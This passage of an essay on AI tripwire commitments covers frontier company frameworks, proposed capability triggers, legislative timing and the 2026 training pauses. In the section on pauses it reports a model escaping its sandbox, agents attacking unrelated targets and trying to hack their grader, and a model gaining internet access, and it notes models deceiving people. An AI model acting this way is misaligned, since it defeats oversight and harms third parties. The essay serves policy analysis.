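In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky accepted that the method works best when people can prevent a distinct disaster, and less well when harm builds up through many small incidents. He doubted that voluntary promises would hold against large commercial opportunities. He thought governments might be able to turn proven commitments into regulation in about two years, or around late 2026.

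### The companies' frameworks

By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a framework of this kind. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in four risk categories. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if the rating was high or lower. Anthropic defined safety levels modelled on those for biological laboratories, with stricter security at each higher level. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities but chose the protections case by case. All three said they would pause if the protections were not ready in time.

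In August this year, OpenAI had early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the critical level for cybersecurity under the company's framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that it did. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. The company required stronger safeguards and launched GPT-6 Astra the same month.

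So a threshold written in advance changed a company's behaviour within weeks. But a framework that permits release once the safeguards are strong enough requires someone to judge them, and here OpenAI did that itself.

Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for the pace of progress, which Cotra believes the company has already crossed. OpenAI wants to go further and put the burden of proof on developers. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. Training would then stop unless the developer could show that continuing was safe, whereas under a tripwire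 it continues unless a test finds danger. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult.

### What goes into a trigger

A usable trigger needs something to observe, someone to measure it, a threshold, a response, and an estimate of how long the response takes. The examples below are illustrative.

| Observable | Threshold | Who measures it | Response | Time the response takes |
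|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success | 28 hours | METR | Congress passes rules it has already drafted | 18 months |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | 50% at any leading company | Outside assessors inside the companies | A funder starts its crash programme | 3 months |
| Help with biological weapons | Novices using the model do half as well as experts on harmless laboratory tasks | A government testing institute | The developer restricts access and tightens security | Days, if it has prepared |
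| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success | No doubling in 18 months | METR | The funder moves money from quick projects to slow ones | 6 months |

The last row covers a slowdown. Planners tend to write triggers only for bad news, and then have no agreed point at which to scale back an emergency programme. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon should double two and a half times in 18 months, so no doubling in that time would be strong evidence that the trend had broken.

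A response has to be ready before the signal that triggers it appears. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole industry deliberately and asks the American government to support an international effort to build them. Even if a government chose the right threshold for a slowdown today, it would have no tested way to carry one out.

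### Where RAND's candidates stand

Sarma and colleagues propose revising plans that assume a long timeline when AI either completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

AI has not met the first trigger on METR's measure. In May, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% success. If that 80% horizon has kept doubling every four to seven months, it is now between six and ten hours. The trigger is also too vague to use. "Multiweek" could mean two working weeks (80 hours) or a full working month (about 167 hours), which is one more doubling. The required success rate matters more. At 50% success, Mythos Preview could already complete tasks of at least 16 hours, which is at most 3.4 doublings short of a working month.

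The second may be much closer. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will pass 50% in about February 2027. But two data points are a weak basis for a trend, and the estimate doesn't quite measure what RAND had in mind. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, people supervised the work, and the figure covers only one company.

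Reaching 50% would also speed up research less than it might seem to. If AI does half of a project instantly and people do the other half at their usual speed, research goes twice as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes after 50%, which makes that a reasonable place for a warning, provided that the response is quick.

The RAND team also lists five areas to watch, each tied to one of the disputes that divide forecasters.

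| Area | What to watch | What it helps to settle | RAND's reading in early 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Tests that memorising can't solve | Whether present methods are enough | Well below experts on FrontierMath | 94% on FrontierMath by September |
| Automation of AI research | Share of tasks automated; AI's part in new research directions | How fast takeoff will be | People still direct strategy and form new hypotheses | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's work in August |
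| Economic value | Productivity, depth of adoption, national statistics | How fast AI will spread | No visible effect on the whole economy | Effects still small |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and whether larger runs still bring gains | Whether scaling will continue | $100 million to $1 billion for a leading run | Technology firms' spending still rising |
| Security-related abilities | Government tests in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous operation | How urgent security measures are | Limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | Astra rated critical in cybersecurity |

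At least two of the five readings went out of date within the year. Sarma and colleagues anticipated this, warning that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI comes in the late 2020s. They want planners to follow several indicators in real time, more like a trading firm than a traditional technology forecaster.

### How early a law has to pass

Suppose a government wants new rules in force by the time AI can complete a month of software work with 80% success. Going from 3 hours to 167, the number of working hours in a month, takes log₂(167/3), or 5.8 doublings. That is about 23 months at one doubling every four months and 41 months at one every seven. Counting from May 2026, AI would reach that level in April 2028 at the faster rate or October 2029 at the slower one.

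*The strongest AI bills yet*, published this month in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

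If Congress waited for the month-long horizon before passing such a law, AI would keep improving for those 18 months. To find a safer threshold, planners can work backwards:

threshold for acting = dangerous level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a 167-hour horizon | April 2028 | October 2029 |
| Horizon when the rules start, if the law passes at 167 hours | About 3,800 hours | About 1,000 hours |
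| Horizon by which the law must pass for the rules to start at 167 hours | 7 hours | 28 hours |
| Horizon by which Congress must begin, if passing the law takes a year | Under 1 hour | 9 hours |

At the faster rate, a law that passed at 167 hours would take effect when AI could do nearly two years of software work unaided, well beyond the 2,000 hours that Kokotajlo required for the Automated Coder. For the law to take effect in time, Congress would have had to pass it by October 2026. At the slower rate, Congress has until about April 2028, so it could take a year to pass the bill and still have a few months left. If AI research speeds up further, the doubling time will shrink and both deadlines will move earlier.

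A company can set its thresholds much closer to the danger because it can respond faster. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also has to count the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do before someone gives that order.

### When triggers fail

AI can cross a threshold without anyone acting on it. It has passed professional examinations and reached the top scores on tests meant to last for years, and Sarma and colleagues observe that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They therefore warn against treating their indicators as tripwires for automatic responses. In their view, people can't specify a threshold well in advance, people argue about what it means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. They would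 instead use the indicators to guide regular assessment and give people a shared vocabulary.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues the opposite. It imagines a commitment from 2020 to pause AI development if models appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' goals. Since models have now done such things, or nearly done them, the essay argues that companies should pause as if they had made that commitment. Hindsight makes it easy to choose conditions that AI has since met, so the example is weak evidence about what people in 2020 would have agreed to. But it shows how a threshold that sounded alarming six years ago can seem ordinary by the time AI crosses it.

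RAND's approach has a similar weakness, since officials can review evidence indefinitely. An automatic response, such as restricting access to a model, makes sense where delay is dangerous and the response is easy to reverse. A compulsory review is safer for a licensing law or a treaty. Planners can set a deadline for the review and require anyone who decides against acting to publish their reasons.

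Even a fairly reliable trigger can produce many false alarms. Suppose a trigger fires in 80% of cases where AGI arrives early and 20% of cases where it doesn't. With a 30% chance of early arrival, 37% of alarms would be false. Waiting for two independent signals of the same quality would reduce that to 13%, but the planner would then miss 36% of early arrivals instead of 20%. One signal is enough for a response that takes few resources, and a second is worth waiting for before one that takes many. In practice, the second signal helps less than this because most indicators depend on the same new models, so they aren't independent.

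Tests also become too easy to measure further progress as AI improves. METR's tests could barely measure a 16-hour horizon, so nobody could currently tell whether AI had reached 167 hours. Timing one professional on each of 50 month-long tasks would take more than four working years, though several people could share the work. If a government wants to use this trigger in 2028, somebody has to start building the tests now.

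The companies hold the best data on whether AI is automating their research, but they have reasons to keep it private, including competition and fear of regulation. If crossing 50% brought restrictions, a company would have an incentive to count more of its work as led by people. Sarma and colleagues describe disclosure as a collective action problem because no company wants to publish such figures alone. They suggest joint commitments or information-sharing arranged by governments.

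Outside assessors are a partial answer. Anthropic has promised them access much like an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares this arrangement to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. In November OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would carry out its first assessments of this kind. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them when the findings became awkward.

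Competition can keep companies from acting on a trigger even when everyone can see that it has fired. Karnofsky suggests that early commitments include an escape clause, which lets a company stop complying if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a race that close, one rival without a commitment could release all the other companies from theirs.

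### Pauses and delays in 2026

AI companies can change their plans quickly after an incident. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In this incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites the early evidence about Astra.

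Planners could name specific incidents as triggers for changing the plan. For example, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, and it now runs frontier training without live internet access. An escape from a sealed environment is easier to recognise than the point when a given percentage of research is automated, although by the time one happens, the protections have already failed once.

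Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident to prompt it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and weight security than it had at the time. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work such as alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

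The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these steps would gain, and two other researchers, Dewi Gould and J Bostock, used its model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Step | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks to the Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland |
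| 14-day wait after every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to the Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

These figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. A six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting period gains more because it applies to every model, but *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) points out that researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All the estimates rest on the same forecasting model, so their agreement adds little confidence.

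In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures. Even the 60-day wait would gain only about a third of a year. Amodei replies that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He opposes a complete halt because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

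His critics think this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead.

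Others doubt that Anthropic should be the one to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example while in the lead also pushes its rivals to go faster. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asks whether the delay was just a normal gap between training runs. Anthropic published no threshold beforehand, so outsiders can't easily check.

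How much a delay helps also depends on what people do with it. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety instead of capabilities, they do more than 11 years of one person's work, and security improvements made during the delay could protect every later model. But if the problem needs years of research, as Lifland believes, Anthropic's delay shows that a company can respond quickly and still gain far too little time.

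Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about using capability thresholds to control the pace. Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland sees more promise in limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research. Lifland expects that people will inevitably dispute which models are too dangerous while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A regulator could enforce a computing limit without settling those disputes. The limit would do a lot of unnecessary damage if AGI were decades away, so a government unsure of the date could pass it now and bring it into force only when AI leads half of the research at any major company. Outside assessors would have to be in place by then to measure that share.
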